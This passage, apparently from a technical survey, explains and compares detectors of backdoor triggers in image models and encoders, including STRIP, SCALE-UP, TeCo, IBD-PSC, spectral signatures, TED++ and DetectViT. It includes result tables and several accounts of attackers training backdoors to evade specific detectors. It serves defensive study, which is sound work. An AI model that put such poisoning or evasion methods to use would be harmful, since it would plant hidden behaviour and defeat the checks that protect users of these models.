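| Incoming image | Probabilities, first blend | Probabilities, second blend | Entropies | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
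| Clean | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 1.49 and 1.30 | 1.39 |
| Triggered | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.16 and 0.28 | 0.22 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags only the triggered image.

H measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each blend. It does not measure whether the predicted class changes between blends, although Gao and colleagues explain the method by saying that the class varies for clean images. If the model predicted dog for the first blend and ship for the second, each with probability 1, H would be 0 and the detector would flag the image. STRIP therefore works only if the overlays make predictions for clean images uncertain. They do this less well for handwritten digits, where clean images had an average H of about 0.2, than for CIFAR-10, where the average was about 1.

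To set the threshold, the defender calculates H for clean images, fits a normal distribution and takes the percentile that matches the desired false alarm rate. For one CIFAR-10 model, H had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30 on clean images. The lowest 1% of that normal distribution lies below 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27, close to the threshold of 0.28 that the researchers used.

At a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, STRIP detected all triggered images in four of five tests and 98.15% of the handwritten digits with a white square. It also worked on a faint patch blended at a weight of 0.1 and on a cartoon cat blended over the whole picture. Ten overlays were enough on German traffic signs, where the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

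STRIP has difficulty detecting triggers that work only on images from certain source classes. The model responds to such a trigger together with features of a source class, and an overlay can obscure those features. Gao and colleagues tested a trigger on CIFAR-10 that made the model classify images from seven classes as "horse" 98.2% of the time, but worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Clean and triggered images still had different distributions of H, but they concluded that a defender with no triggered examples could not use this difference, and they excluded such triggers from the attacks STRIP is meant to stop.

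*MISA* (2021) reports that placing the trigger on the main part of the image can give a higher entropy than clean images, so no threshold separates triggered images from clean ones. STRIP also does badly on warping triggers, probably because the overlay hides the slightly displaced edges that the model has learned to recognise.

### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixels

Many commercial services return only a label, which is not enough for STRIP. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) designed SCALE-UP for this case. Earlier work had found that brightening a trigger's pixels did not weaken the attack and sometimes strengthened it. A defender doesn't know which pixels belong to the trigger, so SCALE-UP brightens every pixel in the image.

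The detector makes five copies of the image by multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 and capping the results at the maximum brightness. It then runs the model on each copy. The score is the share of the five labels that match the original image's label, and the detector flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. This takes six queries, including the one for the original image.

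The basic version needs no clean images. A second version uses 100 per class to correct for some classes keeping their label more often than others. The correction made little difference, raising the average AUC from 0.928 to 0.933 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.905 to 0.909 on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the basic version had an AUC of 0.971 for the white square and 0.918 for the warp, compared with 0.989 and 0.475 for STRIP.

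Guo and colleagues also argue theoretically that if the network behaves like kernel regression (a simpler model), it will assign every brightened triggered image to the target class as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. That is a poisoning rate of 50%, far above the rates in most attacks, so the argument gives little reason to expect the same result at realistic rates.

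The limit on brightness causes a more practical problem, because multiplying the pixel values can erase the trigger. Suppose a faint pattern raises a dark pixel from 60 to 70. Multiplying by 3 gives 180 and 210, so the difference grows from 10 to 30. But if the pattern raises a brighter pixel from 120 to 140, both values become 255 and the difference disappears. At the largest multiplier, every pixel with an original value of 24 or more reaches 255, so a white square can disappear as the background around it turns white. A clean picture made of pure black and white doesn't change at any multiplier, so it keeps its label.

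An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can train the model to give brightened triggered images their true labels. This reduced SCALE-UP's AUC for the patch on CIFAR-10 to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. However, a little random noise greatly reduced the resulting backdoor's success rate, so a defender who uses SCALE-UP and also adds noise to incoming images might stop this attack.

### TeCo: comparing fifteen kinds of damage

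Liu and colleagues' detector, TeCo, also needs only labels and no clean images. It uses a standard set of 15 image corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, each at five levels of severity.

For each corruption, the detector raises the severity from 1 to 5 and records the level at which the label first changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded levels, and the detector flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. For example, with four corruptions instead of 15, a clean image whose label changes at levels 3, 3, 4 and 3 has a score of 0.43. A triggered image with recorded levels of 1, 6, 6 and 1 has a score of 2.5. The two images have similar average levels, but the triggered image's levels vary much more between corruptions.

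The procedure takes up to 76 queries per image, including one for the original. It takes fewer when labels change early, because the detector then skips the higher severities. Lowering the maximum severity also saves queries, and Liu and colleagues found that this usually had little effect on the AUC.

They tested seven attacks on five datasets with two networks each, leaving out one attack on the largest dataset because it took too much computation. The average AUC was 0.943. They also tried a threshold of 1 for all attacks and models, as a defender without clean images might. Average accuracy was then about 79%, and only 65% for the convolutional network on Tiny ImageNet. The average AUC for that network was 0.969, so the scores separated clean and triggered images well, but the threshold was in the wrong place. TeCo can therefore run without clean images, but a defender would do better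 with some to set the threshold.

TeCo would miss a trigger that stopped working at about the same severity under every corruption. Liu and colleagues tried to train such backdoors by penalising differences in how clean and triggered images react to corruption. With the weakest penalty, TeCo's AUC for the white-square trigger on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.911 to 0.675, but the attack success rate also fell, from 95% to 30%.

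They conclude that an attacker who evades TeCo loses performance. The loss was small for ISSBA, whose pattern varies from image to image. TeCo's AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.591, while the attack success rate fell only from 97.2% to 91.7% and accuracy on clean images from 92.7% to 89.8%. The same attack failed to evade TeCo on German traffic signs and on CIFAR-100, where the AUC remained about 0.91. An attacker would therefore have to test the evasion on each dataset, which is easy for someone who trains the model.

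### IBD-PSC: amplifying the model instead of the image

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids SCALE-UP's brightness limit by amplifying the model's parameters, which have no upper bound. It amplifies γ and β, two learned numbers used in batch normalisation. This step, found in many convolutional networks, standardises the values passing through a layer, multiplies them by γ and adds β.

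The detector multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in the last few of these layers. To choose how many, the defender starts at the output end and amplifies one more layer at a time until the model misclassifies more than 60% of 100 clean images. The defender then makes four more versions, each with one more amplified layer than the last. The detector averages the five versions' confidence in the label that the unmodified model predicts, and flags the image if the average exceeds 0.9. The defender needs the model's weights and has to store the extra versions, but each image needs only six predictions.

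Hou and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that enough amplification makes a backdoored model assign every image to the target class. The prediction then changes for a clean image from another class but not for a triggered image. By the same argument, the prediction should also stay the same for a clean image from the target class, causing a false alarm. In their tests on CIFAR-10, this happened to 0.2% of such images with the white-square backdoor and 69.2% with the warp backdoor.

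The detector remained fairly effective when the attacker trained the model to stay accurate under amplification. Its lowest AUC was 0.819, for the warp. Hou and colleagues attribute this robustness to the choice of layers, which usually differed from those the attacker had used in training. However, according to *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), IBD-PSC has difficulty with triggers that work only for particular source classes, as does STRIP.

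### The same attacks for every detector

The original scores are hard to compare because each paper chose its own attacks, networks and settings. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider this a general problem in backdoor research. Their benchmark, *BackdoorBench*, provides common code for 16 attacks and 27 defences, including STRIP, TeCo and FREAK, so researchers can test them under the same conditions.

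Hou and colleagues tested all four detectors on the same attacks, using the official code and default settings for the three older ones. In each cell of the table, the first AUC is for CIFAR-10 and the second is for a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.931 / 0.840 | 0.962 / 0.967 | 0.998 / 0.978 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
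| Blended picture | 0.453 / 0.799 | 0.644 / 0.531 | 0.675 / 0.958 | 0.998 / 0.989 |
| Physical object (PhysicalBA) | 0.884 / 0.618 | 0.969 / 0.932 | 0.748 / 0.926 | 0.972 / 0.994 |
| Visible pattern that varies (IAD) | 0.962 / 0.528 | 0.967 / 0.322 | 0.909 / 0.927 | 0.983 / 0.994 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.469 / 0.563 | 0.672 / 0.563 | 0.923 / 0.903 | 0.984 / 0.967 |
| Faint pattern that varies (ISSBA) | 0.364 / 0.768 | 0.942 / 0.945 | 0.901 / 0.945 | 1.000 / 0.989 |
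| Spatial transformation (BATT) | 0.449 / 0.554 | 0.959 / 0.967 | 0.914 / 0.690 | 0.999 / 0.998 |

All four detectors work on the patch. Each of the three older ones fails on at least one other trigger, but not always the same one. The brightness problem may partly explain SCALE-UP's low scores for blended pictures, since a faint pattern disappears where the picture is bright. It can't be the whole explanation, because SCALE-UP detects ISSBA well, and ISSBA's pattern is also faint.

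An AUC well below 0.5, such as SCALE-UP's 0.322, means that the detector tends to score clean images as more suspicious than images with the trigger. Reversing the decision rule would help against that attack, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when to reverse it.

IBD-PSC scores best in every row, but Hou and colleagues invented it, and results for the older detectors vary a great deal between papers. For IAD's varying pattern on CIFAR-10, STRIP has an AUC of 0.962 here but 0.283 in a test by Liu and colleagues with a similar network. For the blended picture, TeCo has 0.675 here and 0.935 in its inventors' test. For the warp, SCALE-UP has 0.672 here, while Guo and colleagues reported 0.918. These differences are as large as many of the differences between detectors, so a small lead in one paper is weak evidence that a detector is better.

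Liu and colleagues also compared TeCo with Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector. On CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network, the frequency detector had a higher AUC than TeCo on the white square (0.989 against 0.911) and on IAD (1.000 against 0.905). But on the warp, its AUC ranged from 0.43 to 0.66 across all datasets and networks, while TeCo's ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The two methods could therefore complement each other.

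### False alarms in the retests

Hou and colleagues also measured false alarms on CIFAR-10, separately for the target class and the other nine. For the white square, SCALE-UP flagged 72.74% of clean images from the target class and 29.00% from the others. Each class makes up a tenth of the test images, so the overall rate is 0.1 × 72.74% + 0.9 × 29.00% = 33.4%. The same calculation for all eight attacks in this test gives 23% to 33% for SCALE-UP and 2% to 14% for IBD-PSC.

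The high rate for the target class may be a side effect of the brightening. Multiplying the pixels often turns the corner of a clean photograph white, which could activate a backdoor whose trigger is a white square in that corner. The model would then predict the target class, so its prediction would stay the same for an image already in that class.

*RPP* (2026), which proposes another detector, includes a newer comparison of three of the methods. The table gives averages over ten tests, first with classes of equal size and then with an imbalance ratio of 200, which normally means the largest class has 200 times as many images as the smallest.

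| Detector | Detection rate, balanced | False alarm rate, balanced | Detection rate, imbalanced | False alarm rate, imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 57.1% | 16.6% | 10.4% | 19.2% |
| SCALE-UP | 79.3% | 21.2% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| IBD-PSC | 91.3% | 9.9% | 43.2% | 24.2% |

Even with balanced classes, the best of the three detectors wrongly flags about one clean image in ten. Individual results vary widely, and STRIP's detection rate ranges from 0% to 98.5%. With imbalanced classes, SCALE-UP does no better than guessing, and STRIP flags clean images more often than triggered ones. This may be because a model trained mostly on a few large classes tends to predict those classes when it is uncertain, so clean images also keep their predicted labels when disturbed. Many real datasets are imbalanced, but most of these detectors were developed on CIFAR-10, whose classes are equal in size.

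A defender can't always reduce false alarms by choosing a stricter threshold. With five multiplications, SCALE-UP's score has only six possible values. If more than 1% of clean images have the highest score, the defender can keep false alarms below 1% only by flagging nothing.

This happened in *IDEA* (2026), which tested the detectors on AI agents that operate graphical user interfaces. At a target false alarm rate of 1%, SCALE-UP never raised an alarm on any of the backdoored models. STRIP detected 93.7% of the patch triggers with a false alarm rate of 1.1%, but at most 16.9% of any other kind of trigger. More multipliers would give SCALE-UP a finer scale, but would help only if clean and triggered images reacted differently to the additional ones.

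### Other tasks and other kinds of input

These detectors depend on how the model turns an input into a prediction, so they don't transfer easily to other tasks. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted STRIP and TeCo to semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel instead of the whole image. Both were ineffective, and the TeCo scores of clean and triggered images overlapped heavily. A backdoor in such a model may change only part of the output, while the rest responds normally when the image is disturbed.

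Results for speech show that these methods depend heavily on how inputs are processed. In *STEP* (2026), STRIP still detected some triggers almost perfectly when they were sounds added to a recording, with an AUC of 99.97% for a simple tone. TeCo's AUC fell as low as 4.77%, because its corruptions damaged ordinary speech more than the triggers. SCALE-UP did no better than guessing. *STEP* explains that multiplying an input's values amplifies a trigger only if the model normalises all inputs by the same fixed amounts, as image models commonly do. An image model that adjusted each picture's brightness separately could likewise undo much of SCALE-UP's multiplication.

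## Outliers in the model's internal features

Detectors such as STRIP and SCALE-UP classify an image based on the model's outputs. A defender with access to the model's internals can use its internal features instead, which a trigger can change a lot even if it barely changes the pixels.

Suppose an attacker adds one grey pixel to pictures of planes and labels them as birds. The wings are still evidence for "plane", so the network can match the label only if it gives the pixel more weight than the rest of the picture. If a plane picture normally scores 10 for "plane" and 2 for "bird", the pixel has to raise the "bird" score relative to the "plane" score by more than 8. The poisoned planes' features therefore contain a signal from the pixel that ordinary birds' features lack.

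### The spectral signatures algorithm

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used outliers in the model's internal features to clean a training set. The method works on singular values, not image frequencies.

1. The defender trains a network on the suspect data.
2. For all n images with one label, the defender records the features R(xᵢ) from a late layer.
3. The defender centres the features by subtracting the class average R̄.
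4. A singular value decomposition gives the top singular vector v, the direction along which the centred features vary most.
5. Each image gets the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
6. The defender removes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images they expect.
7. After doing this for every class, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

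The method needs no clean images, but the defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, with triggers as small as one pixel. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. Across the eight attacks in their main results, the filter removed 95% of the poisoned images when there were 250 and 99.7% when there were 500. Before filtering, the attacks succeeded 74% to 99.9% of the time. After filtering and retraining, the success rates were within one percentage point of those for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, too few for the retrained network to learn the trigger.

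The filter removes the same number of images from every class, poisoned or not. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of these are clean, a false alarm rate of 7%. With a limit of 500, the rate is 14%. The retrained networks were still about 92% to 93% accurate, so this loss is tolerable when cleaning a large dataset. But the defender can't tell from the removed images which class the attacker chose, or whether there was an attack at all.

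The same calculation failed on raw pixels because photographs differ too much from one another. In the model's internal features, poisoning mainly added one new direction of variation. For two of the attacks, the largest singular value rose by 35% and 85%, while the second largest rose by only 8% and 16%.

### Why a few poisoned images can hide

Let ε be the share of a class's images that are poisoned, and let the trigger shift their features by a distance δ. If clean and poisoned images otherwise vary equally, the variance along the direction of the shift is

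natural variance + ε(1 − ε) · δ²

With a natural variance of 1 and a shift of 4, the variance along the trigger direction is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 16 = 1.76 when 5% of the images are poisoned, and 1.16 when 1% are. Clean images might have a variance of 1.5 in some other direction, perhaps because some birds are flying and others are perched. In that case, v is the trigger direction at 5%, but at 1% it is the direction that separates flying birds from perched ones, and the scores contain no information about the trigger.

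In a class of 1,000 images with normally distributed features, the filter would remove 75 images if 5% of the class were poisoned, including about 47 of the 50 poisoned ones. If 1% were poisoned, it would remove 15 images, but most likely none of the 10 poisoned ones. The change from missing the poisoned images to catching them happens when about 3.2% of the class is poisoned. A stronger trigger helps the defender, since a shift of 8 would raise the variance at 1% poisoning to 1.63.

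These percentages are shares of a single class. In a dataset with ten equal classes, if an attacker relabels 1% of all images as the target class, those images make up about 9% of that class. The method is therefore weak mainly against attacks that need very few images, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, which needed about 50.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if δ² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest natural variance in any direction. In the example, σ² is 1.5, so the guarantee requires a shift δ of 13.4 when ε is 5% and 30 when ε is 1%. These shifts are much larger than those calculated for normal features because the proof holds for features of any distribution.

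The trigger can be detectable even when images in a class vary naturally. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets", at most 6 poisoned images survived the filter in any of 16 runs, and the attack success rate after retraining was at most 0.3%. However, a NeurIPS reviewer of their paper, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), objected that the experiments did not test whether harmless outliers could mislead the algorithm.

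The method also fails when the poisoned images have ordinary features. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on an attack that doesn't mislabel images or show the trigger in them. Of the 800 images, 100 were poisoned. The filter selected 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned ones. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 17.

### SPECTRE: making clean variation equal in every direction

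In the example, the trigger is missed at 1% poisoning only because clean images vary more in another direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by whitening the features, or rescaling them until clean images vary equally in every direction. The variance of 1.5 then becomes 1, so the trigger direction has the largest variance, at 1.16.

The defender has to measure the variation of clean images in a class that also contains poisoned ones. If the defender whitens with the ordinary covariance of the whole class, the 1.16 also becomes 1 and all directions look the same. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that the top direction is then random, and that the filter can even increase the share of poisoned data. SPECTRE instead uses robust statistics, which estimate the covariance of the majority despite a corrupted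 minority.

Whitening can't remove the noise from having a limited number of images. In a class of 5,000 images with 64 independent features, the largest measured variance would be about (1 + √(64/5000))² = 1.24 even if every true variance were 1. A true variance of 1.16 would barely stand out. SPECTRE scores images with quantum entropy, which can combine several suspicious directions instead of relying on the top one.

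According to Hayase and colleagues, SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor whenever a benchmark attack had succeeded, even where earlier methods could not find the poisoned images. A later paper, *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), reports that SPECTRE did well in some cases but could not separate poisoned from clean images in a test on CIFAR-10, although the test applied it only to the target class. That paper introduces an attack on an unusual kind of training set, a large dataset condensed into a few synthetic images, so its results may not apply to ordinary training sets.

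### Clusters and correlations

Activation clustering looks for two groups of images within a class. The defender uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each image's features to the few numbers that capture the most variation. The k-means algorithm then divides the images into two clusters, and the smaller cluster should contain the poisoned images. But k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether the smaller cluster is poisoned.

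Another detector, Beatrix, uses correlations between features, multiplying them in pairs and comparing the products with those of clean images. Suppose that in every clean image of a class, one of two features is 2 and the other is 0, but which one is 2 varies. Their product is always 0. An image in which both are 2 has a product of 4, although neither value is unusual on its own.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) combines the first two methods. It converts each image's spectral score to a rank between 0 and 1 within its class. The clustering flag is 1 for images in the smaller cluster, but only if that cluster makes up at most 35% of the class. The fused score is the average of the rank and the flag.

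Tamang tested this with a 3-by-3-pixel white square on CIFAR-10 and on small chest X-rays, which the model classified as showing pneumonia or not. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Images | Poisoning rate | Spectral AUC | Clustering detection rate | Fused AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
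| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

Both methods failed on CIFAR-10 when 10% of the training images were poisoned, although the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. The 5,000 relabelled images join the 5,000 that belong to the target class, so half of the class is poisoned. Neither cluster is below the 35% limit, so the clustering method flags nothing. The other method measures each image's distance from the class average, which lies halfway between the two groups. If the groups are 4 apart, clean images are centred on −2 and poisoned ones on +2, and squaring these distances gives both groups the same scores.

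At higher poisoning rates, the spectral scores would be higher for clean images than for poisoned ones. In the traffic-sign attack by Wang and colleagues, 10% of the training set is about 3,500 images, while an average class has about 820. Poisoning that many images would make about 80% of the target class poisoned, so the genuine signs would be the outliers.

Ranking within each class also lowers the spectral AUC. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, a third of the target class is poisoned, so even with perfect separation within that class, the poisoned images fill the top third of its ranks. Clean images from the other nine classes are spread over all ranks, so a random one outranks a random poisoned image about a sixth of the time. This limits the AUC to 0.85.

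Fusion clearly improved on the spectral method, but possibly not on clustering. At 5% on CIFAR-10, if clustering catches 96.0% of poisoned images with no false alarms, its AUC is 0.98, higher than the fused score of 0.963. A false alarm rate of about 3.4% would lower it to the fused score. On unpoisoned data, clustering flagged none of the X-rays. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged no images in three runs, and 3.0% and 3.5% of them in the other two.

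Tamang also tried treating an image as suspicious only if both methods flagged it. In the one run where the study makes this comparison, the detection rate fell from 100% to 61.7%, and there were no false alarms to remove because clustering alone had raised none. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) also combines the two methods, for participants who train a shared model without sharing their data.

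### How much the settings matter

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers use good settings for spectral signatures. They studied models that process computer code, where the trigger is a piece of dead code or a renamed variable. They varied the number of top directions from 1 to 50, the share of data removed (10% or 15%), and the model that computes the features. With three kinds of trigger and three poisoning rates, they had 252 combinations.

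The usual settings were not the best in six of the nine scenarios. In those six, the best settings reduced the attack success rate by a further 41.67 percentage points on average. For one trigger at a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with the best ones.

No single setting was best in every case, but good settings were similar among attacks with low poisoning rates, and also among attacks with high rates. The researchers could pick the best setting because they knew the trigger and could measure how often the attack still worked. A real defender can't do this, and so shouldn't expect to match the 4.29% that the method can achieve with the best setting.

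They also found that the share of poisoned examples removed was only weakly related to the attack success rate after retraining, partly because a few poisoned examples may be enough. Every attack in the study succeeded 100% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%. If an attacker poisons 10% of the data and the filter removes nine-tenths of the poisoned examples, about 1% of the data is still poisoned, and the attack may work as well as before. But for the bird class in CIFAR-10, a filter that left 57 of 250 poisoned images stopped the attack. The detection rate for a training set therefore doesn't show whether the retrained model is safe.

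### TED++: following one image through the layers

The methods so far compare many training images. TED++, by Le, Zhang and colleagues, can test a single incoming image by tracking how its features change from layer to layer. If a picture of a plane contains a trigger, its features may resemble those of other planes in the early layers and those of birds only in the later ones. The defender needs access to the model's internals and at least two clean images per class.

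1. The model predicts a class for the incoming image, say "bird".
2. At each layer, the detector sorts the clean images by how close their features are to those of the incoming image. The image's rank is the position of the first real bird in this list.
3. The detector also checks whether the nearest bird is close enough. It estimates a maximum distance for each layer from the distances between clean images of the same class. If the nearest bird is farther away, the incoming image gets the worst possible rank, which is the total number of clean images.
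4. The ranks from all layers form a sequence. The detector uses PCA to learn what clean sequences look like, and flags an image if those patterns reproduce its sequence badly.

With 50 clean images and five layers, a real bird might have the ranks 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, while a triggered plane might have 14, 9, 50, 50, 1. The older detector TED lacks the third step, so it can give a triggered image a rank of 1 because the nearest clean image is a bird, even if that bird is very far away.

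Le and colleagues compared the detectors on nine attacks, with five clean images per class for TED and TED++. On Tiny ImageNet they tested only four attacks and the three strongest detectors. The table gives average AUCs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.691 | 0.771 | |
| SCALE-UP | 0.768 | 0.604 | |
| IBD-PSC | 0.888 | 0.837 | 0.821 |
| TED | 0.830 | 0.907 | 0.693 |
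| TED++ | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.892 |

Most of TED++'s lead over IBD-PSC comes from two triggers that work only on images from certain source classes. For one of them (SSDT), IBD-PSC had an AUC of 0.485 on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing, while TED++ had 0.998. IBD-PSC did better on other triggers, with 0.995 against 0.921 for a blended picture and 0.974 against 0.917 for a warp.

All the AUCs for TED and TED++ on CIFAR-10 are multiples of 1/2,500, which suggests that each test used 50 triggered and 50 clean images. With that many images, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.03, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the difference on SSDT is far too large to be.

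TED++ also needs fewer clean images than TED. On CIFAR-10, cutting the number from five per class to two lowered its average AUC from 0.967 to 0.946, while TED's fell from 0.830 to 0.692. When 40% of the classes had no clean images, TED++ used the model's next best guess if the predicted class was one of them, and its average AUC was 0.880. But 50 clean images are too few to set a threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. Le and colleagues warn that the ranking requires a lot of computation in very deep networks.

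The TED++ paper argues that a poisoned image inherently takes a different path through the network than a clean one. Its evidence includes TED++'s detection of two attacks designed to make poisoned features blend in with clean ones, with AUCs of 0.996 and 0.931 on CIFAR-10. But none of the nine attacks tested was designed to evade TED++ itself.

### Image encoders and attention heads

Many systems use an image encoder, a network that turns an image into features for another model. An encoder doesn't predict classes, so a defender can't check whether the predicted label is stable or find the nearest clean image of the predicted class. A backdoored encoder gives triggered images the features of something else, such as a banana or a plane, and every system built on that encoder can inherit the backdoor.

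Two detectors work directly on the encoder's features. DeDe trains a decoder to reconstruct images from their features. If a picture of a dog has the features of a plane, the reconstruction should look wrong. BackdoorIDS hides more and more of the image and clusters the resulting features. The features of a clean image should change gradually, while those of a triggered image should jump once the trigger is hidden.

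DetectViT compares a vision transformer's attention heads and needs neither labels nor the encoder's output. It calculates its two scores from each head's attention weights a₁, a₂, … (one per tile), which are scaled to add up to 1.

- The overlap score is the average cosine similarity between the weights of every pair of heads in a layer. It is 1 if the heads attend to the same tiles in the same proportions and 0 if they share none.
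- The unevenness score is the variance, across the heads of a layer, of the entropy −Σ aᵢ · log aᵢ, which is higher the more widely a head spreads its attention.

For both scores, the detector keeps the highest value from any layer. Suppose an image has three tiles, and two heads weight them (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The cosine similarity between the heads is 0.26. If a patch on the middle tile changes the weights to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), the similarity rises to 0.995. In the attack on CLIP, the average overlap at the layer where it peaked was 0.998 for triggered images and 0.878 for clean ones.

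Huang and colleagues compared DetectViT with five other detectors. Each table cell gives the detection rate and then the false alarm rate, both in per cent. The table leaves out patch processing.

| Attack | TeCo | SCALE-UP | DeDe | BackdoorIDS | DetectViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, small transformer (BadViT) | 78.0 / 61.9 | 88.7 / 30.7 | 64.0 / 23.3 | 80.8 / 9.7 | 100 / 1.6 |
| Patches, backdoor in the classification head (TrojViT) | 55.0 / 51.8 | 85.0 / 42.0 | 50.2 / 25.8 | 5.0 / 10.8 | 90.8 / 5.9 |
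| Patch, CLIP (BadCLIP) | 99.2 / 39.5 | 91.8 / 65.0 | 55.1 / 28.0 | 93.2 / 16.9 | 100 / 0.2 |
| Faint pattern, LLaVA (BadVision) | | | 7.0 / 29.7 | 96.0 / 16.0 | 96.0 / 3.0 |
| Encoder trained without labels (BadEncoder) | 54.9 / 62.3 | 63.3 / 10.3 | 99.2 / 23.1 | 96.0 / 17.1 | 99.4 / 5.3 |
| The same, with features kept close to normal (DRUPE) | 48.1 / 65.8 | 47.2 / 6.9 | 97.9 / 27.4 | 95.1 / 22.1 | 95.6 / 4.4 |
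| Smooth pattern | 99.6 / 62.4 | 100 / 11.3 | 0 / 30.3 | 0 / 26.0 | 93.4 / 7.1 |
| Clean-label attack | 66.8 / 57.0 | 84.0 / 13.1 | 78.6 / 25.5 | 14.6 / 25.5 | 94.0 / 6.5 |
| Optimised pattern over the image | 12.1 / 29.7 | 95.2 / 17.4 | 73.4 / 24.0 | 45.0 / 12.8 | 99.1 / 0.6 |

DeDe and BackdoorIDS detect the two attacks on encoders trained without labels well, but they raise many false alarms. They do badly when the backdoor is in the classification head, which turns features into a class, because the encoder's features remain normal. This weakness doesn't matter to someone who uses only the encoder and adds their own head.

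Neither of the two caught any image with the smooth pattern. Huang and colleagues suggest that this trigger leaves the features almost indistinguishable from those of clean images. DeDe's AUC of 0.00 suggests a different explanation, because it means DeDe separated the two kinds of image perfectly but scored the clean ones as more suspicious.

DetectViT has the lowest false alarm rate in every row. Its inventors ran the comparison and may have favored it, though this is less of a concern for BackdoorIDS, which comes from the same group. With a threshold three standard deviations above the average, each score should wrongly flag about 0.13% of clean images if the scores are normally distributed. The measured rates are much higher, up to 7.1%, probably because the thresholds came from an unrelated collection of nature photographs. In the LLaVA test, with 100 triggered and 1,900 clean images,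 a false alarm rate of 3.0% means 57 false alarms for 96 correct ones.

It was also the fastest, at 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per image. BackdoorIDS took between 0.2 and 3.3 seconds and TeCo between 1.8 and 4.3. DeDe took at most 0.6 seconds, but the defender has to train the decoder first.

The form of a trigger doesn't always predict which score will detect it. DRUPE uses a patch, but it spreads the heads' attention unevenly instead of drawing the heads together, so the unevenness score accounts for nearly all the detections. That score also accounted for nearly all the detections when the attacker trained the CLIP backdoor to keep the overlap low. Detection remained at 100%, and the attack success rate stayed close to 100%. When the attacker suppressed both scores, detection fell to 0.32% and the attack success rate fell to 14.93%.

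Huang and colleagues name two limits of their detector. It works only on transformers that collect their summary of the image in a separate token. It also can't detect a backdoor that responds to natural features of unfamiliar images, because such images contain no added trigger to draw the heads' attention.

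## Triggers that inspection misses

Every detector described so far assumes something about triggers, for instance that they leave sharp edges or repeat from image to image. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that every detector needs such assumptions, and that each assumption leads to its own kind of failure. Detectors can miss a trigger that is smooth or faint, that moves pixels instead of adding a pattern, or that changes from image to image. They can also miss a trigger that is an ordinary object photographed as part of the scene.

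### Smooth triggers

The frequency classifier built by Zeng and colleagues relies on triggers adding high-frequency content. They tested this assumption with a trigger optimised to have almost none. On German traffic signs, with a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded 97.86% of the time, and the model's accuracy on clean signs was 97.42%, compared with 97.45% without the backdoor.

The classifier detected 55.31% of the signs with the smooth trigger, whereas its lowest rate for the seven earlier triggers was 92.55%. Rejecting the flagged images reduced the attack success rate only to 40.97%.

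Zeng and colleagues then retrained the classifier on examples of the smooth trigger. The detection rate rose to 85.53%, and the attack success rate fell to 13.27%. They don't state the false alarm rate F, but they do give the F1 score, which combines the detection rate D with the share of alarms that are right. If half of the test images were clean, as in their other tests, then

F = 2D/F1 − 1 − D

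On the traffic signs, retraining raised the detection rate by 30 percentage points. The F1 score rose from 0.664 to 0.8628, which implies that the false alarm rate rose only from about 11% to 13%.

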